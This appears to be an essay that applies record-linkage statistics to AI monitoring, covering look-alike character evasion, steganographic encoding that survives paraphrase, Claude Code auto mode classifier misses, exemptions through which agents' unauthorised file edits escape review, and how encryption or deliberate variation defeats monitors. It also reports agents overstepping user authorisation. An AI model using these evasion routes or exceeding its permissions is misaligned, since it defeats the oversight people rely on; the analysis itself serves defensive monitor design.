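Agents can learn to use look-alikes without anyone showing them how. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a small model to solve problems while avoiding a pattern-matching filter. The model learnt to replace forbidden characters with similar-looking ones. It also learnt to swap forbidden words for synonyms, which a skeleton cannot detect.

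### What merging costs

A canonical form merges variants by discarding the differences between them. Sometimes those differences matter.

| Canonical form | Variants that it merges | Different things that it also merges |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case | "Alice" and "alice" | Two passwords that differ only in their capitals |
| Text without punctuation | "e-mail" and "email" | "re-sign" and "resign" |
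| Compatibility normalisation | Full-width and ordinary letters | "10²" and "102" |
| Confusable skeleton | Latin and Cyrillic a | "modem" and "modern", because m looks like r followed by n |
| A command reduced to its operation | Three ways of writing a deletion | Deleting temporary files and deleting the source code |

If a harmless item and a prohibited one have the same canonical form, a monitor that reads only that form must treat them alike and will be wrong about one of them. No later step can correct this, because the information that distinguished them is gone. A coarser form therefore tends to reduce misses and increase false alarms.

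The remedy is to keep the original text and treat agreement on the canonical form as a separate, usually weaker, kind of evidence. In the worked example from the previous section, a surname either agreed (+6.6) or disagreed (−4.3). Soundex allows a third result. With invented but plausible values, the weights might be:

| Result for surname | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same spelling | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.6 |
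| Different spelling, same Soundex code | 0.03 | 0.02 | +0.6 |
| Different Soundex codes | 0.02 | 0.97 | −5.6 |

Agreement on the code alone is nearly neutral evidence, because two strangers have different surnames with the same code almost as often as one person has two spellings with the same code. A misspelt surname therefore no longer counts heavily against a match. Complete disagreement carries a larger penalty than before, because most misspellings now fall in the middle row.

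For a monitor, a match that appears only in the canonical form may be stronger evidence than an exact match. A company's own software may have legitimate reasons to write an access token in the usual way. If the token appears only after the monitor has replaced look-alike characters, an innocent explanation is much less likely. The designer has to estimate the weight of such a match separately and cannot assume that a variant always counts for less than the original.

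### Degrees of similarity

A program can measure how close two strings are instead of deciding whether they are the same. Edit distance, which Vladimir Levenshtein introduced in 1965, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Changing "Smith" to "Smyth" takes one substitution. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 0.8. Standardising the strings first helps. "SIS DOO" and "SIS d.o.o.", which Apple's software failed to match, have a similarity of 0.4 as written and 1 in lower case without the full stops.

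Edit distance counts a swap of neighbouring letters as two changes. MARTHA and MARHTA therefore have a similarity of only 0.67, although swapping letters is a common typing error. Matthew Jaro developed a measure for census records that penalises swaps less. It uses c, the number of characters that the strings have in common, and ignores characters that are too far apart (more than two places in a six-letter name). It also uses t, which is half the number of common characters that are out of order. If the strings have lengths d and r, then:

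Jaro similarity = (c/d + c/r + (c − t)/c) ÷ 3

MARTHA and MARHTA share all six letters. The T and the H are out of order, so t is 1, and the similarity is (1 + 1 + 5/6) ÷ 3 = 0.944.

In 1990 Winkler, in *String Comparator Metrics and Enhanced Decision Rules in the Fellegi-Sunter Model*, added a bonus for strings that begin alike, since typists make fewer mistakes at the start of a word. For each letter that agrees at the start, up to four, the score rises by a tenth of the gap between the Jaro similarity and 1. The first three letters agree here, so the Jaro-Winkler similarity is 0.944 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.944) = 0.961. (Winkler's table of examples lists the pair at 0.967, because it applies a slightly larger bonus than the printed formula.)

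A program must still convert the similarity into a match weight. Winkler took pairs of census records whose true status was known, grouped them by similarity and calculated a weight for each group in the usual way. For first names in St Louis, the weight was 4.6 for identical names, 3.5 at a similarity of 0.90, 0.8 at 0.80 and −4.5 at 0.62. For surnames, a similarity of 0.80 counted against a match, with a weight of −1.5, so each field needs its own curve relating similarity to weight.

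Jaro's simpler rule starts from the weight for agreement and subtracts 4.5 × (1 − similarity) × the difference between the agreement and disagreement weights, but the result can't fall below the weight for disagreement. In the worked example, "Smith" and "Smyth" have a Jaro similarity of 0.867, so the surname's weight is about zero instead of −4.3, and the total rises from 10.9 to 15.3. With one match in 20,000 pairs, this raises the probability of a match from about 9% to 67%.

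String comparison produced a large gain on real records. The St Louis files contained 10,291 true matches, in which a quarter of the first names and 15% of the surnames were not identical. Winkler aimed to keep the rate of false matches at about 0.2%. Without string comparison, the program found 7,899 of the true matches automatically and left another 1,863 for clerks. With Jaro's measure, it found 9,276 and left 545. Better estimates of m and u raised the number found automatically to 9,587, and Winkler's own bonus and curves added only 52 more. Recognising partial agreement therefore mattered much more than choosing the best formula.

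Graded similarity also suits a monitor that searches for a known item, such as a credential that an agent might copy with an error. But it is a poor measure of what an instruction does. "Delete files older than 30 days" and "delete files older than 3 days" have a similarity of 0.97, yet the second could delete an extra four weeks of work. Two instructions that share almost no words can also have the same effect.

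### Rare values and aliases

A program that gives rare names extra weight, as Newcombe's team did, needs a measure of how common each name is. Winkler explains that the program can get this by counting names in the files it is matching. These counts reflect local patterns, such as the many French surnames in Montreal, but the method works only if the files cover most of the population, because almost every name looks rare in a short list. If "George Jones, Inc" occurs once in each of two small company lists, the city may still contain several firms with that name, so the program should also check the address.

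An access token is an extreme case of a rare value. Suppose a monitor finds 12 consecutive characters of a random hexadecimal token in an agent's output. The chance of 12 unrelated hexadecimal characters matching is 1 in 16¹², or about 1 in 280 trillion, so the match has a weight of up to 48 units. Even if the monitor compares the fragment with a million positions in the output, the chance of a coincidence is only about 1 in 280 million, so the fragment is enough to identify the token. The word "password", by contrast, appears constantly in harmless code, so finding it adds little weight. The problem of the short list also applies here, because a sample key from a software manual looks random but may appear in thousands of projects.

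Some variants look nothing alike. Winkler gives the example of a business that appears under its owner's name, "John J Smith", in one list and as "ABC Fuel Oil" in another. Only a stored alias can connect the two. Winkler suggests recording the name variants that clerks have confirmed for each business and the similar names they have rejected, so that nobody has to decide the same case twice.

A monitor can do the same by storing each credential with its standard encodings, along with harmless look-alikes such as the dummy keys in test files. These lists are fast and precise, but they contain only variants that somebody has already thought of or seen, so they are not much use against a form that an agent has just invented.

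### A language model as the comparator

A language model can use general knowledge to compare two strings. For example, it may match "Ltd" with "Limited", or distinguish two streets with similar names. Allen and Hatfield, of the US Federal Reserve Board, tested how much this helps with the names and addresses on sanctions lists.

They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists, covering ten countries. They paired each of these 689 strings with itself, a randomly chosen string, a variant that meant the same thing, and a similar string that meant something else, which made 2,756 pairs. GPT-4o helped them write the variants and the similar strings, in small batches that they reviewed themselves. One larger and one smaller model from each of four other families (Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova) then rated every pair from 0 to 100.

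For the address "Via Lorenzo Rocci 14" on the list, the variant was "Via L. Rocci, No. 14" and the similar but different address was "Via Lorenzo Ricci 12". Edit distance gives the different address a similarity of 0.90 to the original and the variant only about 0.45. On average, the fuzzy methods gave similar scores to true variants and to strings that merely resembled the original. The language models mostly scored true variants above 90 and the other strings below 10.

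Allen and Hatfield standardised the text before applying the strongest fuzzy method, which selected among several measures according to the lengths of the strings. As noted earlier, the larger language models produced 92% fewer false positives and 11% more detections than this method, averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95. The smaller models produced 80% fewer false positives and the same increase in detections.

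Simple standardisation removed much of the language models' advantage in detecting matches. On the original text, they detected 40% more matches than the average fuzzy method. After 17 standard replacements for names and 37 for addresses, along with changes to case, punctuation and spacing, they detected about 17% more. Their advantage in avoiding false positives hardly changed, which makes sense because standardising brings variants together but doesn't separate "Rocci" from "Ricci".

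The language models were also more than 10,000 times slower. The larger ones took an average of about 180 seconds for 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took about seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore built a cascade, in which fast checks decide the easy cases and a language model decides the rest. The program accepts identical strings at once, then computes the fuzzy score for the other pairs, rejecting those below 45 and accepting those above 98. This resembles Fellegi and Sunter's two-threshold rule, with a language model in place of the clerk. The cascade cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy, and using only the fastest model halved the time again.

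The time saved depends on the share of comparisons that are easy. Half of the study's comparisons were easy by design, so a cascade that skipped the model for nearly all of them would save a little under half the time. In real screening, the great majority of pairs are obviously different, so the saving should be much larger.

The study measures performance on accidental variation. Allen and Hatfield asked GPT-4o for "subtle and plausible" changes, and none was an attempt at evasion. They left out personal names and chose only countries whose main languages use the Roman alphabet, whereas many names on the OFAC lists are transliterated from Russian, Arabic, Chinese or Farsi. The cascade would be weaker against someone trying to avoid a match, because a variant that scores below 45 never reaches the language model, even if the model would easily have recognised it. "John J Smith" and "ABC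 Fuel Oil" would probably score below 45.

The models' decisive scores make the exact threshold unimportant, but they leave few pairs with intermediate scores for a person to review. When such a model is wrong, its score may not indicate any doubt.

Disagreement between two models can reveal doubtful cases. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* describes this approach in an open database of sanctioned people and politicians. After an ordinary matcher has proposed a pair, one model decides whether the records describe the same person, and a second looks for reasons to distrust the decision. If they disagree, a person decides. In one case, two records described deputy members of the municipal councils of Schlins and Schruns in Austria. The ordinary matcher gave them a similarity of 0.97, but the language model correctly distinguished the two villages. The models also make mistakes,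 such as rating it unlikely that a minister of defence could later become prime minister. Kohli found that the errors of different models are often correlated, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it appears.

A monitor can use a language model in the same way, to check whether an agent's output corresponds to a known item or to a description of a prohibited class. This is the only method so far that can recognise a paraphrase nobody has listed. It also introduces a new risk, because a language model, unlike an edit-distance program, might obey an instruction in the strings it compares. OpenSanctions expects somebody to plant such an instruction in an official biography eventually.

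### Rewriting outputs in plain words

A language model can also produce a canonical form by restating a text in plain words before a monitor checks it. Developers have also considered paraphrasing as a way to remove hidden messages. A model might use steganography, which hides a message in something that looks ordinary, to conceal part of its reasoning or pass information to another model. If the message depends on exact wording, a paraphrase should destroy it. Anthropic used this idea to test Claude Opus 4.6 for hidden reasoning. It trained copies of a base model on original and paraphrased reasoning and compared the results.

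Anwar and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing removes hidden content. They trained a model to summarise loan applications in a way that secretly indicated whether the applicant was English or Welsh, and to decide from the summary alone whether to grant the loan. Nationality fully determined the correct decision in the data, while the financial facts alone allowed only about 70% accuracy. They taught the model six ways to encode nationality, two based on formatting, two on wording and two on meaning. With the original summaries, its decisions were 100% accurate for all six. They then paraphrased 1,000 summaries of each kind using a mild prompt and an aggressive one. In the mild prompt, they asked the paraphraser to keep every detail. In the aggressive one, they asked it to disrupt every possible hiding place while preserving the meaning.

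| What carried the information | Accuracy after mild paraphrase | Accuracy after aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Style of headings | 100% | 61% |
| Style of lists | 96% | 74% |
| Choice between two synonyms | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% |
| Invented categories of risk | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphrase reduced only one of the six to chance. The aggressive paraphrase weakened all four that used formatting or wording, but barely affected the two that used meaning. A better paraphraser would not solve this, because a rewrite that preserves a text's meaning also preserves any message carried by that meaning.

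The aggressive paraphrase also damaged 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the type, according to a language model that compared them with the originals. It changed "$11,457" to "more than $11,000" and "12 years" to "a decade and a half". In one summary, it turned annual expenses into monthly expenses without changing the figure, overstating them twelvefold. The paraphraser tended to blur unfavourable figures, and its changes affected decisions. On 2,000 summaries with no hidden content, accuracy fell from 67% to 59% for loans that should have been refused and rose from 71% to 74% for loans that should have been granted.

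Anwar and colleagues planted all six messages, and they note that codes that emerge during ordinary training may be noisier and easier to disrupt. Their results show that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

Meaning survives a paraphrase, which helps a monitor that searches for prohibited content because the monitor has to judge meaning. The same experiment offers some evidence that rewriting helps a reader handle an unfamiliar form. A model that had learnt to judge ordinary loan summaries was only 48% accurate on those with unusual headings. When it first rewrote them in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, close to its 68% on ordinary summaries. Rewriting did not help with summaries that contained invented risks.

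The damage to figures matters for both purposes, but it is easier to contain when only the monitor reads the paraphrase. The monitor can then take amounts, file paths, addresses and credentials directly from the agent's original output and use the paraphrase only for the surrounding prose. If the paraphrase replaces the output, the recipient gets the errors too.

Training can produce a better paraphraser. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues used a model that tracked coin flips with code words for heads and tails. They trained a paraphraser to make this reasoning as useful to an outside reader as it was to the model, with a penalty if the model's answer changed. The paraphraser almost eliminated the outside reader's disadvantage by making the hidden content readable instead of deleting it. A monitor needs this kind of rewriting, but the training required a task with known answers and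 a model that already used the code.

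## What does blocking save, and what does it miss?

Comparing every record in one file of 100,000 with every record in another takes 10 billion comparisons. At the speeds Allen and Hatfield measured, a fuzzy matcher would need about two days, and one of the larger language models would need about 140 years. Fellegi and Sunter used the same file size as their example in 1969, when 10 billion comparisons would have cost too much on even the largest computers.

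Record linkers avoid most comparisons by blocking, which means comparing only records that share some key. AI monitors save work similarly by checking only some actions and letting the rest through. The saving is easy to measure, but the resulting errors are hard to notice because nobody examines the skipped items.

### What happens to the skipped pairs

Fellegi and Sunter's example of a key is the Soundex code of the surname. A program that uses it compares Smith with Smyth but not with Jones. The program treats every pair with different codes as a non-link without comparing the records, so none of these pairs can become a possible link for a clerk to review.

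Fellegi and Sunter express the effect on the two error rates as sums:

false-match rate with blocking = rate without blocking − total u-probability of the skipped vectors that the rule would have linked

missed-match rate with blocking = rate without blocking + total m-probability of the skipped vectors that the rule would have linked or sent to a clerk

The worked example with surname, birth year and postcode shows how large these changes can be. Suppose the program compares only records with the same postcode. It skips pairs that agree on surname and birth year but not on postcode, which the rule would have linked. Such pairs make up 0.020% of non-matches, so the false-match rate falls from 0.023% to 0.003%, or about two million fewer false links in 10 billion pairs. The share of non-matches that clerks must review falls from 3.1% to 0.1%.

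However, the same kind of pair accounts for 18.4% of true matches, mostly records of people who have moved house. Another 1.5% of true matches agree on surname only or birth year only, and would have gone to a clerk for review without blocking. Blocking therefore raises the missed-match rate from 0.03% to 20%.

Fellegi and Sunter suggest choosing the blocks first and then setting the thresholds so that the overall error rates meet their targets. This works only if the target missed-match rate is higher than the share of matches that blocking skips. Thresholds apply only to pairs that the program compares, so in the example no threshold can bring the missed-match rate below 20%.

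### Choosing the keys

*A Survey of Blocking and Filtering Techniques for Entity Resolution* (Papadakis, Skoutas and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard measures of a blocking scheme. The reduction ratio is the share of all possible comparisons that the scheme avoids. Pair completeness is the share of true matches that it leaves available for comparison. The table gives both measures for the worked example, which has two files of 100,000 records. The Soundex row uses the invented values from the previous section.

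| The program compares records that share | Pairs compared | Reduction ratio | Pair completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A postcode | 10 million | 99.9% | 80% |
| A surname | 100 million | 99.0% | 95% |
| A birth year | 200 million | 98.0% | 97% |
| The Soundex code of a surname | 300 million | 97.0% | 98% |
| A surname or a postcode | 110 million | 98.9% | 99% |
| Any of surname, birth year and postcode | 308 million | 96.9% | 99.97% |

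A coarser key finds more matches but requires more comparisons. Blocking on Soundex codes takes three times as many comparisons as blocking on exact surnames, and recovers three-fifths of the matches that exact surnames miss. Running several passes with different keys is often a better trade-off. With one pass by surname and another by postcode, a match is missed only when both fields disagree. Together, these two passes find more matches than birth year or Soundex alone, with fewer comparisons. Papadakis and colleagues recommend repeating blocking with several schemes when the data are very noisy.

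Pair completeness is an optimistic measure because it counts every match that the program compares, including any it then fails to recognise. It is also harder to calculate than the reduction ratio, which only requires counting comparisons. To calculate pair completeness, you need to know all the matches, which the linkage project is still trying to find.

Blocking also changes the base rate. If 50,000 people appear in both files, one pair in 200,000 is a match, but among pairs with the same postcode the rate is about one in 250. The program has to start from the higher rate, and it should give no weight to agreement on the postcode, because every remaining pair agrees on it.

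Fellegi and Sunter compare two blocking schemes by adding the cost of each scheme's comparisons to its expected cost of errors and clerical review. They found no general formula for the best scheme. For a monitor, the harm from one missed action may so far outweigh the savings from skipped checks that a scheme with a high reduction ratio is still a bad choice.

A program can skip some comparisons without missing any more matches. Papadakis and colleagues distinguish blocking, which skips pairs that are unlikely to match, from filtering, which skips only pairs that cannot reach the required similarity. For example, if a program accepts names at most two edits apart, it can skip any two names whose lengths differ by three or more letters. The last row of the table is also, in effect, a filter. Pairs that agree on none of the three fields score −11.7, and the rule would reject them anyway, so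 skipping them leaves the missed-match rate at 0.03%.

### Blocking for text

Ordinary text has no field like a postcode to serve as a key. *Finding Similar Items*, a chapter of the textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets*, describes locality-sensitive hashing, which creates keys that similar texts are likely to share. Without it, finding similar texts among a million documents would take half a trillion comparisons, or almost six days at a microsecond each.

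The program first splits each text into short overlapping runs of characters. With runs of three, "noon" becomes "noo" and "oon". The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs that occur in either.

The program then puts all possible runs in a random order and records, for each text, the first run it contains. The chance that two texts have the same first run equals their overlap. This is because every run that occurs in at least one of the two texts is equally likely to come first among them, and the texts get the same result only if that first run is in both.

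Repeating this with 100 random orders gives each text a list of 100 results. The program divides the list into 20 bands of five and compares two texts in full only if they agree on all five results in at least one band. If their overlap is s, they agree throughout a given band with probability s⁵, and fail to do so in all 20 bands with probability (1 − s⁵)²⁰. So:

probability that the program compares the pair = 1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰

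| Overlap | Chance of comparison |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 18.6% |
| 0.5 | 47.0% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% |

The method skips nearly all dissimilar pairs and only about one in 3,000 pairs with an overlap of 0.8. The designer can move the steep part of the curve by changing the bands. *Finding Similar Items* recommends a lower threshold when misses matter more than speed. Using 25 bands of four, for instance, raises the chance that a pair with an overlap of 0.4 is compared to 48%, so the program skips fewer moderately similar pairs but does more work.

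These percentages depend on overlap in characters, not in meaning. If "the library closes at noon" loses the final "s" in "closes", the new sentence has an overlap of 0.81 with the original, and the program almost certainly compares the two. The paraphrase "the library shuts at midday" has an overlap of 0.36, which gives a 12% chance of comparison. The Morse code version has no overlap. A monitor that used this method to decide which outputs to compare with a list of prohibited texts would let most paraphrases through at this step.

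### What auto mode checks

Many AI monitors contain a step like blocking. The Codex reviewer, for example, receives only requests to leave the sandbox. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which screens conversations with a chatbot, uses a lightweight check to select exchanges for a more compute-intensive one. Claude Code's auto mode exempts some actions from checking and also runs a lightweight check before a more compute-intensive one. Anthropic has published error rates for each stage of auto mode.

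Claude Code originally asked the user to approve most commands and file changes. According to Anthropic, users approved 93% of these requests and tended to stop reading them carefully. Auto mode replaces the user with a classifier, but in the design Anthropic first described, two groups of actions skipped it. The first included actions that cannot modify anything, such as reading and searching files, and any actions the user had allowed in advance. The second was changes to files inside the project folder, which Anthropic exempted to avoid delaying routine coding, reasoning that developers could review them through version control. Everything else went to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

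In linkage terms, the exemption for reading and searching is a filter with respect to deletion, because an action that cannot modify anything cannot delete a file. The exemption for project files is closer to blocking, because most changes to those files are harmless but they are not guaranteed to be.

The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in two stages. In the first, the model was instructed to give a one-word answer without reasoning and to deny when in doubt. If it denied the action, a second stage gave it the same input with an instruction to reason carefully, and this decision was final. Most actions passed the first stage, so the system seldom spent compute on reasoning.

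Anthropic instructed the classifier to judge an action by its real effect and not by the text of the command. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the program. If the agent joins several commands, the classifier has to judge them as one action. This makes the classifier's decision depend less on surface form, but only when its input contains enough information to work out the effect.

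Anthropic deliberately withheld some information. The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Without the explanations, the agent could not persuade the classifier that a dangerous action was safe. Without the results, hostile instructions in a file or web page could not reach the classifier directly. (A separate probe scanned those results and warned the agent about suspicious content.)

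In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's explanations and the tool results to the input made the classifier worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. With only the tool calls as input, the classifier had the fewest misses but denied actions that users had plainly requested. The chosen input omits tool results, so if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the job in a list or made up the name.

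### The first published evaluation

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, many of which used obfuscation. The overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or somebody flagged it afterwards.

| | Harmless actions denied | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
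|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage changed the error rates in the same directions as blocking does in record linkage: false alarms fell and misses rose. This has to happen whenever the second stage can only clear actions that the first has flagged. If the first stage misses a share a of prohibited actions, and the second wrongly clears a share b of those it receives, then:

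total miss rate = a + (1 − a) × b

Here a is 6.6% and b is about 11%, which gives 17%. On harmless actions, the second stage corrected about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage alone would deny 850, and both stages together would deny 40.

The second stage accounted for about 10 of the 17 percentage points in the miss rate, so better reasoning there could more than halve it. But even a perfect second stage would leave a miss rate of 6.6%, because it never receives those actions. To go lower, the designer has to make the first stage flag more actions or give it better information. Both stages received the same input, so neither had any information that the input left out.

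The classifier missed nine of only 52 overeager actions, so the 17% miss rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The figure also applies to an early version of the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, constructed synthetic attacks on the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improved version caught about half of the held-out attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% does not describe ordinary use.

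### Actions that never reach the classifier

We can learn little about the exemption for project files from Anthropic's two-stage figures. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in a setting where this exemption mattered a great deal. They gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to do things like cancel old computing jobs, delete old code branches or restart faulty services. Each environment contained things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it had to leave alone.

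The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected things outside the user's request. Auto mode denied 27 of these. The classifier examined another 64 and allowed them. The remaining 51 were changes to project files, so the classifier never examined them. Even a perfect classifier would have missed these 51, which make up 36% of the unsafe actions.

The exemption was based on the assumption that dangerous changes would come through shell commands, but the agent used whichever tool was available, without trying to avoid the classifier. For example, the list of jobs was a file inside the project folder, and the agent edited it when it could not find the usual command for cancelling a job.

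The effect on the overall error rates again resembles Fellegi and Sunter's result. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it examined and denied 31.9% of the safe ones. Including the exempt file changes raises the miss rate to 81.0% and lowers the false positive rate to 19.8%.

Ji and colleagues stress that their miss rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the requests to be close to the limit of what the user had authorised. They tested only one model, in April 2026, and used artificial projects where files controlled jobs and services. In an ordinary software project, a much smaller share of the dangerous actions might be file changes. The study is better evidence that an exemption can let dangerous actions through than of how often this happens.

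Auto mode has since become the starting mode for interactive sessions, after a study in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands that it denied. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, auto mode still exempts changes to files in the working folder from review, except in a list of protected locations. A later check now covers some of this gap, like a second blocking pass with a different key. The agent needs the classifier's approval to record a change in the project's history or upload it, and the classifier checks whether the changed code would send secrets outside the project when it runs.

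### Keys that are costly to change

Linkers prefer keys that seldom change. A date of birth is a more stable key than a postcode, because people move house. The choice of key matters more for a monitor, because an agent can often easily change how it carries out an action. A key that depends on a tool's name or the words of a command can fail whenever the agent does the same thing another way.

Users' permission rules show how broad a key based on names can be. According to Anthropic, 5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had a rule allowing every shell command. Another 43% had rules allowing any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can do nearly anything a shell command can. If these rules stayed in force, the classifier would never check the commands most capable of causing damage. Auto mode therefore suspends them and keeps only narrower rules, such as one that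 allows a particular code formatter.

An action's effects are harder to change than its appearance. An agent can delete a file in many ways, all with the same result. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a monitor built around this idea. For each proposed shell command, Caper saves the state of an isolated container and runs the command there without network access. It then produces a short report of the files changed, the connections attempted and any protected data read. A language model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and gives the agent a reason.

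Wu and colleagues give the example of "make clean", a common command for removing temporary files. What it deletes depends on instructions in a project file called a Makefile. The command may remove only temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A monitor that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

To test this, Wu and colleagues created 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. They paired each task with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. They then varied the information about the commands that they gave one language model.

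| Information given to the model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins with a wrongly denied command |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects observed by Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A suspicious model could prevent most of the harm without observing anything, but only by also denying commands in most of the safe tasks. Predicting the effects prevented even more harm but did not reduce false alarms. The model could distinguish the dangerous tasks from their safe twins only by observation.

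Wu and colleagues also replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with Caper. Harmful outcomes fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden damage. On a more varied set of 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, they fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The first result probably overstates the usual benefit, since Wu and colleagues built those tasks to hide damage from anyone reading the command. They also ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so neither result measures the system that Anthropic's customers use.

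Running the command first added about half a second for each command that Caper allowed. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full record of what the command did. Shortening the record is a kind of blocking, because the model cannot consider an event that the report omits. Caper partly compensates by giving the model a count of the omitted events of each kind.

Observed effects are not always a reliable key. Caper can undo changes inside the container, but nobody can recall data that has left it, so the container has no network access. Neither benchmark included an attacker who knew about Caper and tried to defeat it.

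Auto mode now relies somewhat more on observed facts, which do not depend on how the agent describes its action. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks the state of the project and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private, because the same upload may be routine to a private destination and a leak to a public one. When a command's effect can't be determined, the classifier can require a clearer form. For example, Anthropic says the classifier denies certain deletions if the command refers to the target by a label that nothing in the conversation explains, but the agent can try again with the full path.

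### When several keys fail together

Multiple keys help most when they fail for different reasons. In the table of blocking schemes, passes by surname and postcode together skip 1% of matches. That figure is 5% multiplied by 20%, which assumes that changes of surname and address are unrelated. But people often change both when they marry. If three-fifths of those whose surnames differ have also moved, the two passes skip 3% of matches. A pass by birth year would recover most of them, because neither marriage nor moving changes it.

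The same applies to the first stage of a monitor. Suppose that two lightweight checks each miss 10% of prohibited actions, and an action skips the resource-intensive check only if both pass it. If their misses are independent, only 1% of prohibited actions skip the resource-intensive check. If the same change of form defeats both, 10% still skip it, and the second lightweight check only sends more harmless actions for review. Pairing a text scanner with a check on where the data are going therefore helps more than pairing it with a second text scanner.

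Apple's sanctions screening needed this kind of independence. Allowing for different spellings of a company's name would have caught SIS at the start, but not the firms that later took over its apps, because their names really were different. Apple therefore also began to screen the people and banks that received the money, since an owner can easily change a company's name but still has to be paid somewhere.

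## What changes when the variation is deliberate?

Fellegi and Sunter allow match weights to be reused provided that the "record generating processes are unaltered", and anyone who chooses a spelling to avoid a match alters them. The m-probabilities reflect how often typists make errors and people move house, so they do not apply to a person who is trying to make their records disagree.

In the worked example with surname, birth year and postcode, the thresholds are +5 and −5. If a person falsifies one field, the pair of records still scores about 10 or 11, and the program links them. Falsifying two fields brings the score close to zero, which sends the pair to a clerk. Falsifying all three brings it to −11.7, and the program rejects the pair. Honest errors produce this result in only 0.03% of matches, but a person who knows which fields the program compares can produce it every time.

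Suppose one matched person in a hundred deliberately changes every field the program compares. The overall miss rate rises from 0.03% to about 1%, which still looks excellent, although the program misses everyone who set out to avoid it. Recalculating the weights does not help, because the correct weight for a pair that agrees on nothing rises only to −6.6. Since 97% of pairs of strangers also agree on nothing, rejecting such pairs is still right on average. Fellegi and Sunter's theorem concerns averages over all matches and all non-matches, so it gives no guarantee about the particular pairs an opponent would choose.

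### Content that a monitor cannot read

Leaving a field blank is even easier than falsifying it. Fellegi and Sunter give a missing field zero weight. This makes sense when a clerk has skipped a box, but it helps a person who hides a field that would have identified them.

The credential monitor described earlier has the same weakness. Suppose an agent sends a credential to a new destination without having opened a credentials file. If the scanner can read the data and recognises the credential, the action scores 12.1 and the monitor denies it. But the score falls to 2.3 if the agent encrypts the data first and the monitor gives unreadable data a weight of zero, so the monitor allows the action.

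Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020) analyse this problem in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, using American college admissions as an example. Applicants can submit scores from the SAT, the ACT or both. Those who took both can hide the worse score, and the college cannot distinguish them from applicants who took only one test. If the college accepts people who report only a high ACT score, people with a high ACT score and a low SAT score will leave out the SAT. In the paper's example, the most accurate rule therefore rejects everyone who reports only a high ACT score, including honest applicants who never took the SAT.

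Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if applicants can never get a better result by hiding information. They show that for every classifier there is a truthful one that gives the same results as the original does when applicants hide whatever benefits them. A designer therefore loses nothing by considering only truthful classifiers, and does not need to guess how well applicants understand the system.

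A strictly truthful monitor would have to deny the encrypted upload, because it would deny at least one readable version of it. This would also block a lot of harmless work. It is better to treat unreadable content as a possible link. The monitor holds the action back, obtains a readable version and judges that. If nobody can produce one, it denies the action or refers it to a person. Hiding the content then only delays the decision. The monitor has to unpack the data itself or check that the readable version produces the same file, since the agent could otherwise hand over something harmless.

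The cost depends on how often content is unreadable for innocent reasons. Krishnaswamy and colleagues point out that if this never happened, a decision-maker could simply reject everyone who withheld anything. But agents have ordinary reasons to send content that a monitor may not be able to read:

- Compressed files save space. A monitor can open the standard formats, but not an archive whose password it lacks.
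- Web developers minify code, which means removing spaces and shortening names so that pages load faster. A monitor can restore the spacing but not the original names. It can rebuild the file from the source code if the project contains it.
- A text in a less common language is not hidden at all. If the monitor reads Welsh badly, sending every Welsh text for review makes Welsh speakers pay for the monitor's limitations.

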